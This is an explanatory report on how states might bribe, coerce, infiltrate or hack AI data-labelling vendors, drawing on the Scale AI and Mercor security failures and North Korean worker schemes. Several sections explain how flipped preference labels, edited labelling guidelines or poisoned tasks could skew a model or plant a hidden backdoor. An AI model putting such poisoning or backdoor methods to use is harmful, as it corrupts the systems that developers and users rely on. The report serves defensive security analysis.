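# Protecting AI data labelling vendors from bribery, coercion and sabotage by states

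## What do labelling vendors do, and why might a state target them?

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict text, using an enormous body of writing and code, which gives it general knowledge and fluency. The second stage, post-training, teaches it to follow instructions, do tasks well and behave acceptably. Post-training uses much less data, and people create a good deal of it specifically for training, by writing answers for the model to imitate, judging its attempts and setting it problems to practise on. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google buy much of this work from labelling vendors, outside companies that recruit labellers, usually as contractors, and sell what they produce.

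Many people outside the developer can therefore see what it is trying to teach its next model, and can change what that model learns. This is why state compromise of a vendor would matter. "State compromise" here means any control or influence a government gains over a vendor or its workers, whether by payment, pressure, placement, ownership or hacking.

### One batch, from order to model

Suppose a developer's researchers find that their model writes poor marketing copy. They write a specification that covers what sort of requests the model should handle, what separates a good answer from a bad one, and how many examples they want and in what format. They often include samples of the model's current failures. The vendor turns this into guidelines, recruits people with the right background, tests them and assigns the work. Reviewers, often contractors too, correct or reject the results. The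 vendor may also mix in gold questions, which are tasks with a known correct answer, to catch people who guess or cheat. After the vendor delivers the batch, the developer runs its own checks, combines the batch with data from other vendors and its own staff, trains the model on the mixture, and tests whether the marketing copy has improved.

The process is much less clear to the labellers themselves. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, follows a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya who took work with Mercor, one of the largest vendors. An AI interviewer questioned Katya by video. The offer required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on Katya's own computer. Katya then joined a chat channel where several hundred people were inventing questions that users might ask a chatbot, writing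 an ideal answer to each, and listing in detail the criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Nobody told Katya whose model it was, and managers referred only to "the client".

The project stopped after two days. A few days after it was cancelled, Mercor offered Katya another job, rating conversations between a chatbot and real users. The induction call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed. Withholding the client's name offers some protection, but Katya could still read the prompts, the criteria and, on the second job, the conversations of what appeared to be Malaysian and Vietnamese users practising their English.

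The chain may include companies the developer doesn't know about. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the business news site 虎嗅网, describes an order in China worth 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. At that price, it reports, about 5% of the items were labelled carefully and the other 95% were padding. This is trade reporting about one country, and the motive it describes is money. But someone with a different motive could exploit the same structure, because the developer's contract is with the top company and the work is done several companies down.

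### The four products

The simplest product is an example answer to a request, written by a labeller. The developer trains the model to make each word of the example more probable, given the request and the words before it. The model learns to imitate whatever the labeller wrote, including any wrong facts or slanted phrases.

Preference data records which of two or more model answers a labeller judged better. It costs less to produce because judging an answer takes less time than writing one, and it works for qualities that people recognise more easily than they produce. Training a model on it requires some mathematics, described below.

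Rubrics are written lists of criteria for grading an answer. One for a legal memo might give points for naming the right statute and spotting the missed deadline, and take points away for an invented case. During training, the main model writes many attempts, another model usually checks each against the list, and the total score becomes the reward. According to 凤凰网, a program can test whether code runs but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so developers have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down the criteria for good work. One labeller's rubric may be used to grade thousands of attempts, and any mistake in it is repeated each time.

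The fourth product is the practice task for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model tries something, gets a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The vendor supplies a simulated workplace (an "environment"), a task to do in it, and a verifier, which is the program or rubric used to judge whether the model succeeded. Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, describes startups building fake copies of Salesforce and Excel as environments. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Mercor says that its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for post-training a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and that first-attempt success on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor sells the tasks, so there is reason to treat its figures with some caution, but a gain of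 eleven percentage points from fewer than 2,000 tasks suggests that each task can have a considerable effect on a large model.

Tasks can also be broken by accident. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of software repair, after finding substantive problems in 59.4% of 138 tasks it checked, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). A task deliberately broken by a saboteur would therefore arrive among many that were broken by accident.

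### How a comparison becomes a score, and what a flipped label does

A labeller who prefers answer A to answer B has given a ranking, and reinforcement learning needs a number. Developers bridge the gap with a reward model: a second model that learns from preference data to score answers, and whose scores then steer the main model's training. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

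P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so equal scores give a probability of one half.

If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a labeller will choose A about 73 times in 100. If the labeller does choose A, training raises A's score and lowers B's, each in proportion to the shortfall in the prediction, 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. With a step size of 1, the scores become 2.27 and 0.73, and the predicted chance of A rises to 0.82.

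Now flip the label, so that the record shows B as the winner. The reward model gave that outcome only a 27% chance. The shortfall is therefore 0.73, and the push is nearly three times as large, in the wrong direction. A falls to 1.27, B climbs to 1.73, and the predicted chance of A drops to 0.39. The worse answer now has the higher score, and the main model, which training pulls towards whatever scores well, will drift towards answers like it. False labels pull hardest exactly where the reward model was most confidently right. (That also makes them stand out, which is some help to anyone checking.)

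Real training takes tiny steps over many comparisons, so one bad record does far less damage than this. Suppose 100 labellers judge the same pair and 90 honestly choose A. The formula fits that split with a score gap of ln(90/10) ≈ 2.20. If an attacker flips 20 of the 90, the split is 70 to 30 and the gap shrinks to about 0.85, with A still ahead. Reversing the order would take 41 flips. An attacker would need many labellers to make the model worse at everything, but fewer to corrupt it on a subject where the developer has only a handful of comparisons. Poisoning experiments have measured how few corrupted examples can be enough.

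Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the same formula to the main model. An answer's "score" is how much more probable the main model makes it than a frozen copy saved before this training does. Training on each comparison raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, so a flipped label affects the main model directly.

### Who sells, who buys and who does the work

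Figures for the whole market are rough, and *Feeding the machine*, a long feature on the industry, warns that no good statistics exist. It reports estimates from investors and insiders that total spending was over $10 billion a year as of late 2025, nearly all of it from about five companies. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a white paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing *Time*, says each leading developer spends about $1 billion a year. Five companies spending that much would account for only about half the total, so either spending grew quickly during 2025 or at least one of the figures is a guess.

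The vendors' own revenue figures are more reliable. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and roughly two-thirds of revenue went to contractors. In November 2026 investors put in $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026). Surge AI had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 and about 110 employees in 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Surge AI*, which also lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic as customers. With so few employees, Surge relies on contractors to write its training data,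 and it operates partly through subsidiaries with other names, such as Data Annotation.

Scale AI, long the best-known vendor, sold a 49% stake to Meta for about $14 billion in 2025. Hovde notes that some of Scale's other customers then doubted its neutrality and looked for alternatives. So developers already care who owns a vendor, at least when the owner is a competitor. They also spread their work across vendors. Researchers told Palazzolo that Anthropic, for example, has tried many of these startups. This limits what any single vendor can see or sabotage, but it gives developers more vendors to vet.

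The number of people who do the work depends on who is counted. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform in a given week, and 凤凰网 repeats that figure. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports the company's claim of more than five million experts in its "network", which presumably includes everyone who ever signed up. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates. None of these figures is broken down by country, which is the information a security officer would want first. Hovde says in general terms that the largest vendors have American headquarters, many use labellers around the world, and Indian companies are growing. Sapien, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, employs labellers in many countries, particularly China, where the government attracts the industry with cheap loans and office space.

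For years the typical job was tagging images and text for small sums. That work still exists, as the yuan-an-item subcontracting shows, but the money has moved to people with professional training. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising that rate for civil rights attorneys. In China, 虎嗅网 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of how a real user worked through something, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete, step-by-step record of a piece of office work. A few Chinese vendors charge a thousand times the prices at the bottom of the chain. This shift changes the target for an attacker, because corrupting or copying crowd work means reaching many people who each contribute little, whereas a specialist field may have a few dozen contributors, each writing rubrics and tasks that matter a great deal.

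American vendors also sell to Chinese developers, and these sales led to a public quarrel among vendors in late 2026. Forbes, as summarised by EconoTimes, estimated that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The estimate is weakly sourced, since it comes from two entrepreneurs who said they had it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The news site ChinaTalk named nine vendors in connection with such work, though the strength of the evidence varied. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that founders of two rival vendors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor over its Chinese sales. Mercor's chief replied that these sales make up less than 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy American models. Mercor's revenue had reached $2 billion a year by June, so 1% would be $20 million. If his figure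 and the $500 million estimate are both right, nearly all of the Chinese labs' spending goes to other vendors. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia to win more clients there, including Chinese developers.

Selling training data to a Chinese company bears on the motive for theft. A developer that can buy a vendor's standard products has little reason to steal them, but it has more reason to steal material the vendor made for a particular competitor, which it cannot buy. The sale itself is not state compromise, and nothing in this reporting suggests that it involved any.

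### Stealing data and spoiling it

A vendor can leak secret information, which is a confidentiality failure, or deliver data that has been altered or falsified, which is an integrity failure. The same bribed reviewer could cause both, but a state gains different things from each.

Whoever obtains stolen data can train models on it. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, written just after criminals broke into Mercor in March 2026, compares the thieves' alleged asking price of $1 million with the more than $1.5 million that Mercor was paying its contractors every day. A buyer might have got months of expert work for less than a day's wages, though Kannegieter notes that outsiders did not know how much of the stolen material was training data. Kannegieter also expects Chinese developers to seek such material, inferring this from their alleged large-scale copying of Claude's outputs,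 but gives no evidence of a purchase.

The instructions a developer gives a vendor may be more valuable to a state than the answers the vendor produces. Hovde points out that successful vendors work alongside a developer during training and so learn a lot about its models and which capabilities it wants to improve. A specification for ten thousand tasks in one branch of chemistry shows where the developer thinks its model is weak and what it plans to sell or study next, and a leaked rubric shows how it defines success. An intelligence service would also want the vendor's personnel files, which identify specialists who do secret work for AI developers and include their contact details and interview recordings, because it could use them to choose people to approach.

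A state might corrupt a vendor's work for several reasons. The crudest is to waste the developer's time, since bad data makes the model worse at something and the developer loses weeks finding out why. A subtler aim would be to tilt the model's answers on a subject the state cares about, such as a territorial dispute. The most alarming is to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour, such as writing code with a security hole, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Vendors also produce tests, so a state could falsify the measurements and leave the developer believing that a model is safer or more capable than it is.

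A state can benefit from theft much more easily than from sabotage, because a stolen file is useful immediately and the thief can check what it contains. A saboteur has to get false data past the vendor's reviewers and the developer's filters, and the data's effect then has to survive mixing with other data and later training. The saboteur usually cannot learn whether it worked until the model is public. Vendors adapt environments for new customers and sell some datasets to several buyers, according to accounts summarised by EconoTimes, so a government that spoiled a shared product might also spoil its own companies' models. Custom work for a single client does not carry this risk. A state might still accept a low chance of success, because a working backdoor would give it leverage over every organisation that uses the model, whereas a theft is eventually discovered or the stolen material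 becomes outdated.

### Who the attacker might be

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists nation-states, state-aligned groups, cybercriminals, corporate competitors, insiders and people with few resources as plausible sources of it. The list is reasonable, but these actors differ greatly in what they want and how long they can wait.

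The lowest tier of threat is opportunistic labellers, who pad their work or paste in a chatbot's answers to earn more per hour. This is very common, and it harms the data even though the labellers don't intend to harm a model. The next tier is criminals, who steal what they can sell but have little reason to corrupt anything, because there is no open market for spoiled training data. Sabotage needs a sponsor who gains from another party's failure. A competing company could be one, though it would risk ruinous lawsuits.

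An intelligence service has the fewest limits. It can pay a labeller more than the vendor does, or threaten relatives who live within its reach. It can place people with genuine qualifications at the vendor, who do honest work for a year or two and rise to reviewer. It can also buy a stake in a subcontractor or have one set up. It can combine any of these methods with hacking, and can keep trying even if most attempts fail. Controls that stop opportunists, such as gold questions and monitoring software, are designed to catch people who are careless or greedy. A labeller whom a state pays to do good work until instructed otherwise will pass them. Contractors and hacking groups that work part-time for a government fall between criminals and intelligence services. They have some of the government's money but are much less patient.

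Criminals have stolen data from a labelling vendor, and subcontractors have sold padding as expert work, but a state corrupting a frontier model through a vendor remains a fear rather than a documented event. Hovde treats sabotage as a worst case and cites no instance. Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and picks out four cases: users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to misbehave in 2016, manipulation of Wikipedia and of the image dataset LAION, a study of corrupted dosing data for the drug warfarin, and the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that plants material on the open web where developers may collect it. None of the four ran through a labelling vendor, and only the Pravda network involves a state's interests. It shows a state-linked group trying to influence what models learn, by a route that requires no bribes and no access. Sabotage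 through a vendor could have gone unreported, since a state that had succeeded would say nothing and a developer that had found out might not say much.

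## What have security failures at labelling vendors shown?

Two security failures at labelling vendors are public in some detail. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had left client documents open to anyone on the web, and in March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor. Both were confidentiality failures, and nobody has shown that a state was involved in either or that anyone corrupted any labels. They are still the best available evidence of how well vendors protect what developers give them.

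### Scale AI's open documents

Scale ran projects for some of its largest customers in Google Docs, many of which it set so that anyone with the link could open them. Business Insider reviewed 85 of these documents, thousands of pages in all, covering work for Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The documents contained internal instructions, training data and project materials, some marked confidential. At least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. Business Insider reported that these described what Google thought was wrong with Bard, its chatbot at the time, and how labellers should fix it. Other files listed workers' private email addresses and named people whom Scale suspected of cheating.

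No hacking was involved. Sharing a link is the quickest way for a vendor to get the same instructions to hundreds of people who use their own computers and may leave within days. Contractors called the system "incredibly janky". The link works for anyone who has it, including people who left the project months ago and anyone they forwarded it to.

Some of the documents were also editable, which is arguably worse. If labellers are supposed to mark down medical answers that give a dose without a source, and a stranger changes the guideline to reward such answers, every labeller who reads the new version will produce wrong labels in good faith. Reviewers will approve those labels because they check the work against the same document. In the earlier example of 100 labellers judging one pair of answers, an attacker had to flip 41 labels to reverse the result, but one edit to the instructions could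 reach all 100 labellers without any bribes.

An edit like that would have a fair chance of being noticed. Google Docs keeps a history of changes, experienced labellers might query an odd rule, and labellers' answers would start to conflict with the expected answers to any gold questions written before the change. A small edit to a long manual on a new project would be harder to spot. Scale's files were exposed to this kind of tampering, but nobody has reported finding any.

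Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems. That stopped further exposure but could not recover copies people had already made. Scale may never find out who read the files, because visitors could open them without signing in. It is also impossible to tell how much business Scale lost because of the exposure, since Meta bought a 49% stake in the company the same month, which gave customers another reason to leave.

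### How the hackers reached Mercor

The Mercor breach began at other organisations. LiteLLM is a free software library that connects programs to many AI models, and TechInformed puts its downloads at nearly 95 million a month. Its developers checked their code with a security scanner called Trivy. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which draws on analysis by several security firms, a hacking group known as TeamPCP had compromised Trivy and used it to obtain a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. The group then used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of the library.

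The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). (The Next Web gives the date as 27 March, but LiteLLM is the better authority on its own releases.) At the average rate, people and automated systems would have downloaded the library nearly 90,000 times in that period. Probably far fewer machines were infected, because many systems request a specific older version, and those versions were safe. The malicious code searched infected machines for passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials, and sent them to the attackers.

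The next step is less certain. Hartman (2026) writes in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, a running log for the security training organisation SANS, that hackers reportedly entered Mercor with a stolen credential for Tailscale, which gives staff a private connection to company systems. Mercor confirmed the link to LiteLLM but did not say in its first statements how the hackers got in. Hartman's account does fit what the security firm Wiz saw at other victims, where TeamPCP tested which stolen keys still worked and began exploring the victim's cloud systems within 24 hours.

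### What the hackers claimed and what Mercor confirmed

Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, then claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents, including passports. The gang also published samples, which appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The samples suggest that the gang had some real Mercor data, but they don't establish how much.

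Interviews and identity documents make up nearly three-quarters, by volume, of the data the hackers claim to have taken. The AI industry worried most about client training data, which is not one of the three categories. Nolan mentions only "unconfirmed reports" that customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were exposed. If the hackers did get a developer's specifications or rubrics, they probably found them in the source code, the database or the Slack messages.

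The four-terabyte figure comes only from the Lapsus$ gang. The gang put it on its site and reporters repeated it. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page from a law firm that represents plaintiffs, explains that the complaint then took its figures from public reporting. The Next Web writes that Mercor "subsequently found" that the breach had exposed about four terabytes, but attributes its breakdown of the data to court filings and the hackers.

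Mercor confirmed much less. On 31 March it acknowledged that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, and told reporters that it had moved promptly to contain the damage and had hired outside forensic investigators. It did not answer Nolan's questions about what Lapsus$ claimed to hold, and Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* also reports no immediate reply. A company that is still investigating often can't say what it has lost, so early silence is weak evidence for or against such claims. Mercor was still more forthcoming than most. Hartman records it as the first organisation to confirm publicly that the campaign had led to a breach of its systems, at a time when Lapsus$ was also claiming to have data from the drug company AstraZeneca, which had said nothing.

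It is also unclear which criminals did what. Nolan cites Wiz researchers who thought that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, which would explain why one group planted the code and the other advertised the data. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* finds that the evidence points to TeamPCP despite the Lapsus$ name. On either account, the motive was money. Lapsus$ put the data up for auction, so a state could have acquired it by bidding through an intermediary, though there is no evidence that one did.

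### How customers reacted

Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely and made no public statement about it. OpenAI said it was investigating but had not stopped its current projects. GRC Report said Anthropic was reviewing its possible exposure, while The Next Web said the company had not commented publicly. The Next Web also understood that Google was assessing the matter.

In July 茄子 reported that Meta's pause was still in force. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, went further and wrote that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, but still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. By early December, no news outlet appears to have reported that Meta had ended the pause.

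Three of the four big customers therefore stayed. Meta had an alternative that the others lacked, since it already owned nearly half of Scale. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025 and at $20 billion in November 2026, despite a breach in between that may have exposed its clients' secrets and its workers' passports. Mercor might have grown faster without the breach, and the customers who stayed may have learned privately that they had lost little. But if a vendor can double its value despite a failure like this, the fear of losing business won't by itself make vendors spend heavily on security.

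### The lawsuits

Lisa Gill filed the first known suit on 1 April, within a day of Mercor confirming the breach. Her proposed class action, in federal court in Northern California, alleges that Mercor's weak security exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. ComplianceHub.Wiki reported five suits in California and Texas by 7 April. *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, published by PYMNTS and citing The Wall Street Journal, reported at least seven by 23 April.

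The plaintiffs plead negligence, breach of implied contract, unjust enrichment and breach of privacy, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*. They allege that the hackers obtained Social Security numbers, recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Some of the complaints concern Mercor's ordinary practices and do not depend on the breach. PYMNTS reports allegations that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and passed the results to clients, used recorded interviews to train AI models, and shared background checks with partners in violation of federal rules. The plaintiffs in one suit also want to hold LiteLLM and the security audit firm Delve liable.

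All of these are allegations, and no judgment or settlement appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The suits may also never establish whether training methods were lost, which matters most to developers, because the people suing are workers whose personal data, such as passports and Social Security numbers, was at risk. No developer is known to have sued Mercor over lost training methods, and one that had lost some would have good reason to deal with it privately, because a lawsuit would mean describing the secret.

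### One vendor can hold several rivals' methods

Competing AI companies keep their training methods secret from one another but share them with the same few vendors. Scale's open files contained work for Google, Meta and xAI. Mercor's customers included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time. The Next Web says the methods can be worth more commercially than the data because a competitor can copy a dataset more easily than it can work out a method.

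Several clients' instructions are more useful to an intelligence service together than separately. One developer's order for thousands of chemistry tasks might reflect a passing interest or one manager's enthusiasm, but if three developers order similar tasks within a few months, they have probably all found that training on them works. A state trying to catch up could use that to decide where to spend its own money, even without copying any examples.

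Spreading work across vendors, as Anthropic and others do, helps protect datasets but makes methods more likely to leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious leak in any year. A developer with one vendor has a 5% chance of losing everything it has sent out. With five equal and independent vendors, the chance that at least one leaks rises to about 23%, but each leak exposes only a fifth of the material, so the expected loss is the same. Smaller, more frequent losses are preferable for a dataset, since a fifth of a dataset is worth roughly a fifth of the whole. But a developer that wants consistent labels has to explain the same method to all five vendors, and any one of them can leak it, so the chance of losing the whole method also rises to about 23%.

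A breach at a shared vendor harms all its customers, but each customer negotiates its own contract and weighs only its own losses. A security measure might therefore be worth its price to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together but not to any of them alone. Osawa reports that Mercor is also courting Chinese developers, which may make its customer list more awkward.

### A vendor's software suppliers are part of its exposure

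Attackers reached Mercor through Trivy, a security scanner, and then LiteLLM, a software library whose developers had adopted Trivy to make their code safer. The attackers did not need to bribe a labeller or fool an interviewer, and more careful vetting of workers would have made no difference. An AI developer that inspected Mercor's offices and staff could easily have missed its use of LiteLLM, and would have been even less likely to ask which scanner LiteLLM's developers used.

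The same exposure exists wherever a vendor keeps client work on someone else's system. TechInformed found from Mercor's help pages that Mercor projects can use Slack for messages, Airtable and Notion for tables and documents, and Okta for logins. Each is another place from which a client's instructions could leak, even though all are common products from established companies, and the client has no contract with those companies covering the vendor's use.

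Some of these weaknesses are easy to fix. LiteLLM says that the attack did not affect customers who ran its official packaged version, because that package specifies the exact version of each component instead of fetching the newest. Vendors can do the same, though they will then get security fixes later. Developers can use contracts to require other measures that limit the damage, such as giving each credential access to very little.

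States use this route too. On 30 and 31 March, within a week of the LiteLLM attack, someone published malicious versions of axios, a popular library for web programming. Hartman recounts that Google attributed the axios attack to a suspected North Korean group. The attack has no known connection to Mercor. Nobody had established how the attackers got the axios maintainer's credential, but it was of a kind that TeamPCP's tools collected. Hartman also notes that stolen credentials had been circulating on a criminal forum with around 300,000 users. A state group may therefore have used access that criminals had stolen first, though this is unproven.

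Both failures at vendors became public because Business Insider had a story to publish and Lapsus$ needed to frighten Mercor's customers. A state using the same stolen credentials would have had good reason to copy the files and keep the breach secret. The Next Web reports that LiteLLM runs in an estimated 36% of cloud environments, so other labelling vendors may well have installed the malicious versions. None has said that it did, but an outsider cannot tell whether those vendors were safe or were compromised and never faced an extortion attempt.

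### The files on the workers

Vendors collect a lot of information about the people they hire, mostly for good reasons. They check passports to know whom they are paying, record interviews to confirm that candidates have the skills they claim, and take screenshots to catch people who paste in a chatbot's answers. If Lapsus$ told the truth about what it took, criminals now have the passport records and interview recordings. The plaintiffs allege that criminals have the screenshots too.

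The lawsuits concern identity theft and fraud. The files' value to an intelligence service looking for recruits is an inference, but it follows fairly directly from their contents. A passport gives a person's nationality and place of birth, which suggest whether they have relatives within a government's reach. An interview recording shows what they know, how well they explain it, and often why they want the work. Background checks can reveal debts or old convictions. A service that wanted someone inside a developer's chemistry project could search the files for chemists, then look for those it could bribe or coerce. Without the files, it would have to find those people one at a time, and many have signed agreements not to say whom they work for.

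The screenshots could expose the client as well as the worker. Monitoring software captures the screen while a labeller works, and the screen often shows the developer's confidential task. A store of screenshots may therefore hold thousands of partial copies of prompts and rubrics, kept apart from the project files. The vendor may guard these copies less carefully because it thinks of them as timekeeping records.

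Mercor can replace a stolen password in minutes, and a worker can get a new passport in a few weeks. But workers can't change their birthplace, face or voice, so the stolen files will stay useful for years after they leave the industry. This complicates the usual advice to vet labellers more thoroughly, because every extra check adds personal data that would help a state get around vetting by recruiting someone who has already passed it.

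## How could a state gain influence over the people who label data?

A state could place its own people in a vendor under false names, or bribe or threaten existing workers. States have done all of these at other kinds of companies. There is no public case of a state doing so at a labelling vendor, so most of the evidence comes from related fields such as remote programming and customer support. Labelling itself provides evidence only about false identities, which labellers already commonly use for reasons unrelated to espionage.

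### The trade in labelling accounts

Outlier, Scale AI's platform for people who train chatbots, recruits around the world and pays the customary rate in each country, so a German account earns far more than an Indian one. To open an account, a worker submits a name, address, phone number, tax details and identity papers to a largely automated system. People in low-wage countries have discovered they can buy or rent an approved account from someone in a richer country.

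Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers entered this market under false names for *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the social effects of algorithms. They joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members as "Bartolome", a resident of Spain. A man with a Kenyan phone number, "Felix", wanted Bartolome's personal details to open an Outlier account in that name, which he would use himself or possibly sell. Felix said he prepared ten false accounts a day for work. The reporters let him start opening the account but stopped when Outlier asked for Bartolome's photo ID.

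Bartolome also tried to buy an account. A seller called "Rehan" offered one for $70 and said it paid $35 an hour. After receiving the money, he asked for another $30 for a software add-on, and then for $50 more. Bartolome paid $100 in all and never got the account.

Renting accounts may be more dependable. The reporters posed as a Romanian called "Tudor" and advertised on Facebook for someone to work on an Outlier account for 40% of its earnings. Six people from Kenya discussed terms. Between them they offered expertise in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. One called the offer "not bad" but said the owner of the Canadian account he was using gave him 50%. One said he managed a team of workers and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. A man in India offered access to an Indian account for $25. Few people want Indian accounts because the wages on them are so low.

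Most of this information comes from people with something to sell, at least one of whom was a swindler, and the evidence that the Kenyans had worked on real projects is images that two of them sent. But other reporters found the same trade. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counted at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters alerted it. The number of groups is a poor guide to the number of rented accounts, since AlgorithmWatch found the same contact link posted under several profiles in several groups. Scale's internal documents show that the company has fought fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years and has barred users in some countries from projects to curb cheating.

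AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the person who signed up was the person doing the work, and whether the trade in accounts could let malicious actors reach sensitive material. Outlier's spokesperson answered neither question directly, but wrote that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting any work, and that the company investigates and closes suspicious accounts. Identity verification doesn't stop the trade, because the right person passes it and someone else then does the work. Outlier also mentioned "real-time behavioral signals", which could catch a change of worker, and the 40 blocked accounts suggest that they sometimes do.

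### Why a trade driven by wages would hide an operative

A Kenyan mathematician who uses a Canadian account to get Canadian pay looks to the vendor much like an intelligence officer, because the worker is hiding their location and isn't the person on the identity papers. Labellers with their own accounts can look this way too. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes private WhatsApp groups where workers learn to disguise their locations and to keep several accounts in case they lose one for breaking the rules.

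Suppose a vendor has 10,000 accounts, of which 500 are rented to underpaid people abroad and one is rented to an intelligence operative. A check that catches 90% of rented accounts will probably catch the operative's too. But it will be one of about 450 cases, and the vendor will close them all without any reason to call the police about that one. The operative rents another account the next day. If anyone questions the owner of the closed account, the owner can truthfully say that they rented it to a stranger who needed the work, as thousands of people do.

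An operative is also better placed than the usual renter to keep an account. One of the Kenyans told the reporters that accounts get suspended because people submit poor work, and a state can pay a well-qualified person to take their time over the work.

Someone who rents an account can't choose which project it is assigned to. Two of the Kenyans mentioned accounts with no tasks left or projects that had ended. A state that wanted one developer's chemistry rubrics might have to hold dozens of accounts and wait for one to be given that work, and the most sensitive expert work may go to people the vendor has interviewed. There is no public evidence that any state has rented a labelling account, though there is evidence that North Korea buys other kinds of verified accounts.

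### How North Korea gets its workers hired

North Korea runs the best-documented scheme for placing people in foreign companies under false names. UN Security Council resolutions forbid member states, with few exceptions, to let North Koreans earn income on their territory, so the scheme depends on hiding the workers' identities. Teams of programmers, mostly in China, Russia and North Korea, apply for remote jobs while posing as Americans, Japanese, Ukrainians or whichever other nationality suits the employer.

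Several people work together to get one job. One creates a false applicant using forged papers, a stolen identity or one lent by its owner. Another, with good English, does the interview and then hands the job to a developer, according to Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market*. If the employer sends a laptop, it goes to a helper in the employer's country, who keeps it running alongside many others in what investigators call a laptop farm. The developer controls the laptop from abroad, and a helper often forwards the salary. One farm in Arizona allegedly helped place more than 300 people in technical jobs across the United States, according to Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams*.

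The same teams do freelance work. For *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* (2026), the security research groups Flare and IBM X-Force studied the teams' own files and found timesheets on which one worker might make 300 bids in a day and win about ten jobs. Many freelance platforms ask for identity and bank details and suspend accounts that fail the check. Full-time jobs pay better and last longer, but getting one often requires a Western collaborator. The researchers found that North Koreans recruit these collaborators mainly on LinkedIn and GitHub, and that some collaborators lend their identities without meaning to.

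*The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) gives the fullest estimates of the scheme's size. It was published by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments that includes the United States, Japan and South Korea. The report estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 IT workers were abroad in early 2025 and another 450 to 1,200 were inside North Korea, and that the workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024. It also gives an average of $10,000 a month for each worker abroad and says those at home may earn about the same. These figures are hard to reconcile, because at that average even 3,200 workers, the most the team counts, would earn $384 million a year, which is near the bottom of its range. The team calls its headcount conservative, so there are probably more workers than it lists. Fortune reports a far lower FBI estimate of between hundreds of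 millions of dollars and $1 billion over five years.

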